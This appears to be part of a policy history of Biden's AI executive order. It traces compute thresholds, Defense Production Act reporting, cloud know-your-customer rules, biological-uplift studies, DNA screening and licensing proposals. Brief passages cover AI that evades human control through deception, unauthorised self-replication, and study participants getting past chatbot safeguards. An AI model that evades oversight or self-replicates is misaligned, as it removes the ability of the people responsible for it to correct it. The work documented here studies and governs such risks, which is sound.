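RAND acknowledges that its researchers helped with the order, so Cruz could show that RAND had influence without relying on all six recommendations. The letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee takes two further details from Politico: RAND's "senior information scientist" was among those who supplied the drafts, and the work concentrated on section 4 of the order, which contains both the reports on training runs and the measures on gene synthesis. Alstott used that title when he introduced himself to the Senate.

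According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described the work more mildly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts may describe the same documents, because a written recommendation can be detailed enough to amount to a draft. Neither RAND nor the White House has published the documents, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences came from RAND.

The testimony may not have been the source. In July 2023, two months before the hearing, the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order. Alstott may have been repeating to senators what RAND had already told officials in private. If so, the testimony shows what RAND was recommending but not when the White House first saw the recommendation.

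### Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies

A know-your-customer rule requires a supplier to check and record who its customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Few organisations own enough chips for a very large training run, but many can rent them from a cloud company. Alstott therefore wanted these checks on anyone running a very large computation that might train a powerful AI.

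The Biden administration limited the idea to foreigners. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Another proposed rule would require foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their foreign customers' identities and record their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

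This part of the order covered only foreign customers because it rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The law gave Biden no general power over a cloud company's American customers. He relied on an emergency declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. President Trump had used the same emergency on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to order identity checks on foreign users of American cloud services. Khan made a similar suggestion at CSET that month. Biden's 2023 order took definitions from Trump's and added a requirement to report training runs.

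Leaving out American customers had a limited effect, because an American company that trained a large enough model on rented chips still had to report it as the developer. But the government lost a second source of information, since the cloud company had no duty to report the model if the developer didn't.

The rule for foreign customers also had a gap. Until Commerce set other conditions, a cloud company would have to report a foreign customer's training run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who rented a cluster of 90,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could pass 10^26 operations in about 32 days without triggering a report.

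### Where the number 10^26 came from

The earliest securely dated public source for the number is the first version of the GovAI-led paper, from July 2023. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in a footnote that 10^26 operations was probably more than had been used to train any model to date. They used the number twice in Appendix A, on how a law might define frontier AI, first as an example of a level above which a model might have dangerous abilities, and then as one below which the law might exempt every model. In another footnote, they put the cost at nearly or more than $100 million, close to Clark's later figure.

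They made no definite recommendation, but they explained why a compute threshold would suit a law. It is simple and objective, and a developer can work out before training begins whether a model will cross it, while tests have to wait until the model exists. A company that can afford that much compute can also afford to comply.

They also named two weaknesses of a compute threshold. First, algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. They suggested a threshold that falls by formula as models improve on standard tests. Second, a developer could publish a model just under the threshold, and someone else could then train it past the threshold. To prevent that, they suggested minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth as much compute. The order included neither remedy, though it told Commerce to keep the thresholds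 up to date.

It is unclear where the July paper got the number. The footnote cites an Our World in Data chart of past training runs, which shows how large earlier models were but does not include a proposed legal limit. In April, Muehlhauser had given only the amount of compute that $1 billion could buy, without converting it to a number of operations. At Clark's prices, it is between 8 and 14 times 10^26. The July paper's number also circulated in informal online writing in 2023 as a possible ceiling on training, which would double every year, but it cannot be established who wrote it first.

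The figures in the paper, the testimony and the order could also match without any copying, because 10^26 operations was a natural choice for anyone who wanted a round number just above every existing model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The order's definition of a dangerous model shares more distinctive wording with the GovAI paper, which makes it more likely that the drafters had read the paper.

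The number most likely went from the July paper to RAND and then to the White House, since the dates fit and RAND supplied written material. But an official could have taken it directly from the paper, or heard it from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, which were all negotiating voluntary safety commitments with the White House that summer and had employees who co-wrote the paper.

### A wartime law for a safety measure

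An American president needs a legal basis to impose a new duty on private companies, and Congress had passed no law on advanced AI. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require the reports from developers and cluster owners. Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that the government could direct industry to supply the army. Its best-known powers let officials put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, but it also lets them demand information from companies to judge whether industry can meet the country's defence needs. BIS, the export-control bureau, had long used this power to survey industries such as microelectronics.

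The order's wording had to fit the law, so the Biden administration said the reports were meant to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. On this reasoning, a model's ability to help a terrorist or escape its developers' control was a defect in something the country might need for its defence. The law also meant that the reports went to the office responsible for export controls rather than to a product safety regulator.

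The act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies, which supports using it to ask whether a chatbot can copy itself. One can still object that the law was meant to secure supplies of steel and aircraft, and no court settled the question before the order was revoked. The act also protects confidential information that companies submit, which partly addressed GovAI's worry about leaks.

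The idea was reframed, by the test of instrument, target and purpose. Reporting was still compulsory and still applied to the developers of the largest models, but its stated purpose changed from public safety to national defence. The legal reasoning changed more than the questions did, because officials still wanted to know about biological weapons, loss of control and stolen weights, which were also GovAI's concerns. But officials could not extend a power to collect information for defence into the system of standards and enforcement that the reports were supposed to support, so that system would have needed a new law.

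### The draft rule and the revocation

Commerce began with a survey of leading developers in early 2024. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report quarterly on any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations a second for clusters but raised the minimum speed of the connections between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. BIS had proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024.

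Neither rule was final when President Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, 20 January 2025, and signed his own AI order three days later. Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump told senior officials to end all of his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI models.

The first model widely believed to have crossed the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, four weeks after the revocation. Epoch AI estimates that training it took between four and five times 10^26 operations. Because the order covered planned and current runs, xAI would have been required to report the run while most of the training was going on. It is not publicly known whether xAI did so.

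Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so nobody outside the companies can fully list the models that have since crossed the threshold. If the largest runs have kept doubling in compute about every six months, as notable models did on average after 2010, those of late 2026 would take roughly 5 × 10^27 operations, or 50 times the threshold. The threshold was chosen to be above every model that existed in 2023, but it would by now cover the ordinary flagship products of several companies.

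### Voluntary access in 2026

The federal government became interested in visibility again in 2026. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, an article from that year, attributes this to Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Mythos was too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. An early draft of a new order reportedly would have had the government "vet" the national-security risks of frontier models. The version Trump signed on 2 June dropped that language and invited developers to work with the government voluntarily.

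Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, identifies the order as Executive Order 14409 and describes it as a cybersecurity measure on its face. The order tells agencies to strengthen their own systems, evaluate models' cyber abilities and set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the Treasury runs the clearinghouse, while the departments with most of the government's technical cybersecurity expertise are only consulted.

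In *Rapid Reaction*, a collection of comments from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), one expert welcomed early access to frontier models because it would give security agencies "visibility they have long lacked". GovAI's paper also uses the word "visibility", but for a different arrangement. A company that shares a model early lets officials examine what it has built, whereas Biden's order required companies to tell officials when they were about to build one.

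### The threshold in state law

The 10^26 threshold has lasted longer in state law than in federal policy. California's legislature used it in a safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reports that people who had written such rules called the threshold an imperfect starting point, while critics called it arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a model of that size were needed to cure cancer. Biden's order would only have required the model's developer to send the government some reports. Horowitz's objection had more force against SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties as well.

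Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law counts any further training a developer gives an existing model toward the threshold, which deals with part of the problem GovAI had raised about models published just under it. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

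*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal survey, suggests that the amount of compute used to train a model could also help judges decide whether its developer should have foreseen a harm.

SB 53 does not require developers to announce a training run in advance, so California learns less about new models than Commerce would have under Biden's order. In other ways, the law is closer to the July 2023 paper than the order was. It protects employees who report serious dangers, which was one of GovAI's four routes to visibility and was missing from section 4.2 of the order. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

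## Defining which AI models are dangerous

Biden's reporting rules applied to developers of a "dual-use foundation model", so the drafters of Executive Order 14110 had to define which models were dangerous enough to count. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that people can adapt to many tasks. The order's definition resembles one from the July 2023 GovAI paper, in which Anderljung and colleagues used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

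### The two definitions compared

| Element | "Frontier AI" (July 2023) | "Dual-use foundation model" (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks | Trained on broad data, usable in many contexts |
| Size | "Highly capable", with no figure | At least tens of billions of weights |
| Certainty | The model "could" have dangerous abilities | The model has them, or somebody could easily modify it to have them |
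| Harm | Severe risks to public safety | Serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety |
| Weapons | Lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons | Makes it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive and tailored to individuals | Not listed |
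| Cyberattacks | Unprecedented abilities that could cause catastrophic harm | Powerful attacks that find and exploit software flaws automatically |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "Evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The wording on loss of control is the best evidence that the drafters had read the paper. Both texts use the awkward phrase "through means of deception" where "through deception" would do, and two groups of writers are unlikely to have arrived at it separately. Both also list the dangers in the same order: weapons, cyberattacks, then loss of control.

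Anderljung and colleagues and the order also describe the kind of model they cover in similar terms, but this is weaker evidence because both follow a 2021 Stanford University report that introduced the term "foundation model". Anderljung and colleagues quote the report's definition, including the remark that such models generally learn by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels. The order includes the same remark, but its drafters could have taken it directly from the Stanford report.

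Some of the drafters' changes widened the definition. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of "new" weapons, while the order also covers known ones. The order's definition also includes models whose developers have added safeguards, which fits the paper's argument that safeguards can fail after release.

Other changes narrowed the definition. The order's version excludes a model with 5 billion weights, however dangerous it is. Anderljung and colleagues had also deliberately used the word "could", because they wanted rules to apply before anybody knew what a model was able to do, whereas the order's definition depends on what a model does or could easily be modified to do. The order's reporting section restores some of that precaution by covering developers of "potential" dual-use foundation models.

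The drafters left only one of the paper's four dangers, persuasive disinformation, out of their definition. The opening paragraph of the Biden administration's order does list disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, and a separate section covers labelling AI-generated images, video, audio and text. But the paper's concern was closer to arguments that a model tailors to one reader, and a label does little against those.

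The order does not explain the omission. One plausible reason is that a rule treating persuasive speech as a security threat would have invited a First Amendment challenge, while making chemical weapons has no constitutional protection. The order introduces its list with "such as", so an official could have argued that a dangerously persuasive model still counted.

### From public safety to security

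The drafters apparently combined a list of dangers from AI researchers with a list of harms from a 2001 law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September. The law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would damage "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. The order repeats this phrase exactly and cites the same law where it defines critical infrastructure.

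The change from "public safety" to "security" is smaller than it looks, because the definition still lists safety, though in last place. The drafters may have chosen the 2001 wording because government lawyers already knew it. The geographical scope changed more. Anderljung and colleagues wrote about disruption on a global scale, while the order refers to the nation's economy, health and safety.

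Tim Fist, one of the paper's co-authors, worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Two weeks after the paper came out, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) gave the White House science office a very similar definition of frontier AI in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*. In their definition, the harm was to "public safety and national security".

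Their list of dangers, however, consisted of dual-use science, cyber operations, and operations to deceive or persuade people. The order omits persuasion and has a separate entry for models that escape human control, which their list lacked. The CNAS submission may have encouraged the order's emphasis on national security and even suggested the word "dual-use", but the line on loss of control almost certainly came from the GovAI paper or something based on it.

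### What "dual-use" means

In export law, a dual-use product has both civilian and military uses, and the usual worry is that a foreign army will buy it. Biologists use the term for legitimate research that somebody, not necessarily a foreign army, could misapply to cause harm. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from NIST, the government's standards agency, uses the term in the biologists' sense when it warns that synthetic DNA can advance research or help someone engineer harm.

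The order's definition is closer to the biologists' meaning. It refers to non-experts who might make weapons and does not mention foreign armies. But the label is also familiar to export-control officials, whose department received the reports. A reader who saw only the label could easily have thought the reports were a measure against China.

A practical advantage of "dual-use" over "frontier" is that it still applies to a dangerous model after newer models overtake it. "Frontier" describes a model's position relative to others. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2023 would no longer have been at the frontier by 2026, but it would have been just as useful for making the weapon. The drawback of "dual-use" is that almost any general-purpose technology qualifies, so the rest of the definition has to separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones.

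Neither meaning of "dual-use" fits a model that deceives people to escape their control. Such a model may have no malicious user. Someone who started from arms control would have had little reason to include this danger, but researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had worried about it since before *Superintelligence*. If officials had simply turned an Oxford safety idea into a national-security one, this danger would probably have been the first thing they dropped.

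The drafters kept the phrase in the definition, and the reporting rules also covered tests of whether a model could copy itself. The combination of dangers has lasted. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey from November, describes current proposals for AI "red lines" that cover deception and unauthorised self-replication alongside cyberattacks and help with weapons.

### The CSET and CNAS workshops

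In the summer of 2023, CSET and CNAS held a series of workshops on how a law might define frontier AI and what it should require of developers. Helen Toner of CSET and Fist described the results that autumn. Participants came from universities, civil society and industry, and included supporters and sceptics of regulation. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI contributed technical advice. Toner and Fist did not name participants, and said the conclusions were their own.

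The workshops were not a fully independent check on the GovAI paper. Fist had co-written it with Anderljung and others, including employees of Microsoft and OpenAI, and they had thanked Toner for her comments. At the time, Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

Anderljung and colleagues had conceded that their definition was too vague for a law. They suggested that an expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous abilities and revise it, but warned that the regulator might gradually extend the list and overburden developers. They also considered exempting any model likely to perform worse than the best model already shown to be safe. But a model trained with less computing power might still be more dangerous if its developer used better data or a new algorithm.

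Toner and Fist described two ways to define frontier AI. A law could cover models at or beyond the current cutting edge, or it could cover every model above a certain level of risk. They noted that Anderljung and colleagues had used the risk-based definition, which would eventually include models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the cutting-edge definition was more workable. They reasoned that nobody knew what the next general-purpose models could do, so the government should focus on learning about them.

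Suppose the best model scores 100 on a measure of ability this year and 200 next year, and officials consider any score above 90 dangerous. If a cutting-edge definition covers models within 20 per cent of the best, a model scoring 95 is covered this year but not next year. The risk-based definition covers it in both years, along with every later model that scores higher. The number of models under the risk-based definition therefore keeps growing unless officials decide that society has learned to cope with the danger, while the number under the cutting-edge definition stays small.

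They considered the computing power used in training a useful but insufficient criterion. If strict duties began at a fixed number of operations, companies would find ways to count fewer. Similarly, American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so many customers split large payments into smaller ones. Workshop participants discussed adding other criteria, such as a model's test scores, the money or energy it required, and how many people relied on it.

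They also left open what to do about narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An advanced version of such a model could be dangerous even if it could not hold a conversation.

The order's drafters followed only part of this advice. They chose a risk-based definition, which Toner and Fist had considered less workable, and attached a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations as a temporary test. They did require reports rather than licences, as Toner and Fist had recommended. The drafters and the workshops' organisers knew much of the same work, so the agreement on reports may reflect a shared view rather than direct influence.

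### RAND's warning about biological weapons

RAND emphasized biological weapons more than any other danger in the definition. On 19 September 2023, Alstott told senators that existing AI models could help terrorists and other non-state attackers conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He said that without safeguards, AI would keep lowering the barriers until one person could kill millions.

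RAND was then running an experiment on the same question. On 17 October, two weeks before Biden signed the order, it announced preliminary work in a newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). The final result came out the following January.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether a chatbot gave attackers anything that the internet did not. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers in four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and "LLM A", and one had the internet and "LLM B". The paper does not name the two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

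Four experts in biology and four in security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, which penalised plans that were good in only one respect. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37, while an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

| Teams | Number | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
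|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbot groups | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these came close. No team wrote a satisfactory plan. LLM A refused many questions, so its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its answers needed so much checking that using it may have slowed its teams down.

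Three extra teams, all with a chatbot, took part in one of the scenarios. Two knew little about biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last. The third team was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attributed that score to careful reading of published research on making viruses more dangerous, not to the chatbot. The plan also had an easier assessment, by four experts instead of eight and without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

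The senators probably understood Alstott to mean that AI had made an attack easier. Four months later, his own institution, RAND, found no evidence of this in its experiment. His testimony and the experiment do not strictly contradict each other, since a chatbot that repeats what is on Wikipedia does, in a sense, assist an attacker. Alstott had told the subcommittee that the opinions were his own and not RAND's.

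The experiment was too small to show that Alstott was wrong. Based on the published figures, a chatbot's true effect on a plan's score could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would be large, since the average plan scored about 3.4. Mouton and colleagues also wrote that they had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful to an attacker, and that future models might be different.

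Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that RAND had overstated its findings. The experiment tested whether people could write a plan, not whether they could carry it out, and nobody could check whether the result applied to other chatbots because RAND had not named the ones it used. Walsh made similar criticisms of an OpenAI study in which 100 people looked for the information needed to make a biological threat. OpenAI reported at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. Critics pointed out that the benefit would have been statistically significant without a correction that OpenAI applied.

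### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), supports Alstott's claim. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 and reported that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They argue that people overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and find hard to write down. They judged the models' answers, whereas Mouton and colleagues compared people with and without AI. A correct answer is of little use to an attacker who cannot follow it or could have found it in a journal.

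Two studies from February 2026 did compare people, and their results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

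Only 57 people took part, and some had tested AI models before, so the average member of the public might do worse. But the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, which suggests that more skilful users would gain even more. Almost 90 per cent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty.

In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with some safeguards switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

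Only 4 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 without it. The group with AI succeeded more often at growing cells, at 69 per cent against 55, and tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

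*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the lack of uplift was only partly due to AI helping with thinking but not with handling equipment. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original study had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded.

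But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. If the 12 successes all came from this group, the success rate for the practical step was 41 per cent. Bad decisions therefore caused much of the failure, and the AI models' advice had often been bad.

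Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. That is a good reason to expect a repeat of the trial to show a larger effect, although better advice would not remove the practical difficulties. SecureBio's scientists consider those difficulties a weak defence. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills.

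The evidence suggests that Alstott overstated what the models of 2023 could do but was right about the direction of change. It also exposes a problem with the order's definition, under which a model is dangerous if it "substantially" lowers the barrier for non-experts. The models of mid-2025 substantially lowered the barrier to solving problems on a computer, but probably not the barrier to laboratory work. An official applying the definition would have had to decide which barrier mattered.

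The focus on non-experts may also be too narrow. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, of scientists using its Claude chatbot for biological research with worrying potential uses. Such scientists already have the practical skill that the novices lacked, so even a little help might be enough.

### The lower threshold for biological models

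For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses, the order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, one-thousandth of the general threshold. By Jack Clark's method of estimating costs, a training run of that size costs about $104,000, which many universities could afford. The threshold could therefore have applied to academic laboratories as well as large AI companies.

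This threshold did not come from the July 2023 paper. Anderljung and colleagues had excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought more specific laws should deal with them. One of their examples was a drug-discovery system that researchers had redirected to look for poisons. It proposed more than 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons.

The case for a separate rule came from biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease. Mouton and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, which distinguished language models from biological design tools. Language models could increase the number of people able to cause harm, while design tools could increase the harm a skilled person could do, for example by suggesting changes to a virus. This idea also came from Oxford, but from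 a different group of researchers than the one that wrote about frontier AI.

Existing law also offered a precedent. Fist and colleagues noted that US arms export rules already covered some algorithms and models for designing toxic agents, and that the government had a policy on dual-use life-science research. They added that such rules mostly applied to purpose-built tools, and so could miss a general-purpose chatbot with the same abilities. The order covered both kinds of model, with a threshold for each.

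The lower reporting threshold did not fit well with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition required broad training data and tens of billions of weights, but the threshold applied to "any model" trained mainly on biological sequences. By the rule of six operations per weight for each fragment of data, a model with 5 billion weights would cross 10^23 operations after about 3.3 trillion fragments. Its developer could have argued that it owed no report because the model was too small to meet the definition.

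The lower threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer who trained a model on 40 per cent genetic sequences and 60 per cent ordinary text could claim the general threshold and use up to a thousand times as much computing power without reporting it. But the thresholds were temporary, and the order told the Defense Department to have the National Academies, which advise the government on science, study the risks from models trained on biological data.

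The threshold lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. RAND has continued to treat the two kinds of model separately. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers had done a great deal to evaluate the risks from both, but much less to find practical ways to reduce them.

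### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene-synthesis screening is one of the more practical measures, and it does not depend on knowing how dangerous any AI model is, because someone who learned from a chatbot how to make a virus would still need the DNA. Scientists often order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

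Governments can monitor DNA and AI chips more easily than they can stop knowledge from spreading, because both are physical products. DNA is harder to control than chips in one respect, because a customer can order short pieces from several companies and join them together. Alstott therefore wanted companies to screen all DNA longer than 50 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. He also wanted checks on buyers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

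DNA companies began screening voluntarily, long before people worried about chatbots, and the Department of Health and Human Services published guidance for them in 2010. The order directed the White House science office to build on existing guidance with a new framework for identifying dangerous sequences and checking customers. Agencies that fund biological research would require scientists to buy only from companies that followed the framework, and the Department of Homeland Security would test whether the screening worked.

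RAND's recommendation thus supported a policy that biosecurity specialists had been developing for years. AI gave them a new reason for the policy and a prominent order to include it in, but its purpose was still to prevent someone from making a pathogen.

Screening has survived the change of president better than the rules on AI models did. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes this to an unusual combination of support from both parties, which see screening as a matter of national security, and from companies that want the requirements written into law. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want such a law, since competitors can save money by not screening. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules.

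The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a new federal policy on DNA screening still applies only to federally funded research. Biden's order had the same gap. NTI wants Congress to extend the policy to everyone else. Terrorists are unlikely to seek federal research grants, so the policy can stop them only if the companies that screen DNA orders from government-funded scientists also screen all their other orders.

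## Licensing, safety testing and protecting models from theft

The strictest rule that researchers proposed in 2023 was licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to release a powerful model, or even to train one. People at both GovAI and RAND suggested it. The Biden administration instead persuaded companies to promise to test their models, and required some of them to report the results.

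### Proposals for a licence

In the July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues described three ways to make developers follow safety standards. Companies could certify themselves. A regulator could fine offenders, name them publicly or bar them from the market. Or the government could require a licence, which would let officials stop a dangerous model before anybody used it.

They distinguished a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one. The first would resemble the approval of a new drug, which a company can sell only after testing. For the second, they cited as precedents the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before test flights and the federal programme that registers and inspects people who handle dangerous germs. They thought a licence to develop might be needed because thieves can take a model before its release and because developers often use new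 models internally first. An applicant might have to show that it could protect the model and had assessed the risks before training began.

The paper did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, on the grounds that licensing might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It called for the government to invest first in standards, reliable tests and expert staff. It therefore treated licensing as an option for later, if models became dangerous enough and weaker rules looked inadequate.

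Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had been blunter 11 weeks earlier, on 19 April, when Senator Joe Manchin asked what Congress could learn from its failure to regulate the early internet. "I think we need a licensing regime," Matheny replied, according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wanted the government to be able to say that models above a certain size and ability "can't be freely shared around the world", and to require security guarantees before anyone deployed them. He argued that others could steal technology Americans had built for harmless purposes and use it for cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation.

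The trade publication FCW reported the remark in *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*, and Anderljung and colleagues quoted it at length in a footnote. So the only visible borrowing on licensing went from RAND to the GovAI-led paper.

Matheny's written statement for the same hearing did not mention licences for AI models, but RAND's researchers had clearly been thinking about licensing before he gave his answer. On the day of the hearing, his colleague Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to the Omidyar Network.

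Matheny did not repeat the call when he testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June. His written testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asked the government to ensure that developers assessed risks before training a model and tested it before deployment. He explained one way to do this in his answers to the committee, published in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Cloud companies that sold computing to the government would have to impose safety tests on all their customers, including those with no federal contract. He compared this to the rules protecting human research subjects, which federal contracts can extend to a research organisation's partners. Large cloud companies want government business, so such a condition could have reached most leading developers, perhaps without a new law.

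In September Alstott returned to the idea of licensing, though he avoided the word. He told a Senate subcommittee that independent assessors should examine the most powerful models before training, at intervals during it and just before deployment, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Under his proposal, officials could hold back a model that was not safe enough. The aviation agency licenses commercial launches, so an equivalent review for AI would in effect have been a licence.

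In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Senator James Lankford asked what "responsible AI" meant. Alstott answered that physics has no category of responsible rocket launches, and that regulators refuse to approve rockets pointed at people's houses. The comparison explains the aim well but makes the job sound too easy. Engineers can calculate where a rocket may fall, but Alstott had told the senators that the science of testing AI for dangerous abilities was at an early stage.

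He also pointed out that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, but that none had clear authority over a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. He suggested giving that authority to the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or an independent agency.

### The legal basis and the threshold in Matheny's testimony

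Matheny's written testimony resembles Biden's executive order much more closely than his remark about licences does. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his April statement, he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Six months later, the order used the same law to demand much the same information. The main difference was that Matheny was advising the Defense Department, whereas the order gave the job to Commerce. A 1950 law on military supplies was an unusual basis for AI safety rules, so this match is better evidence of RAND's influence than anything in Alstott's later testimony.

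The April statement also suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. In June, Matheny changed this to 10^26 operations, the number in the order. The two thresholds may be nearly the same, because 10^27 bit operations on 16-bit numbers is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations if counted as in the 2022 chip rule.

The June testimony gave the number 10^26 two weeks before the GovAI-led paper came out, which makes it less likely that RAND took the number from the paper and passed it to the White House. RAND's researchers may have seen a draft, since the authors had held a workshop on one, but the paper does not thank Matheny or Alstott. RAND may equally have worked out the number itself.

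The order was much less strict about hardware than Matheny's proposal, which would have required reports on clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. The order's reporting threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

### CSET's different advice

Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, testified beside Matheny in June and beside Alstott in September. The two think tanks addressed the same questions at both hearings and did not always agree.

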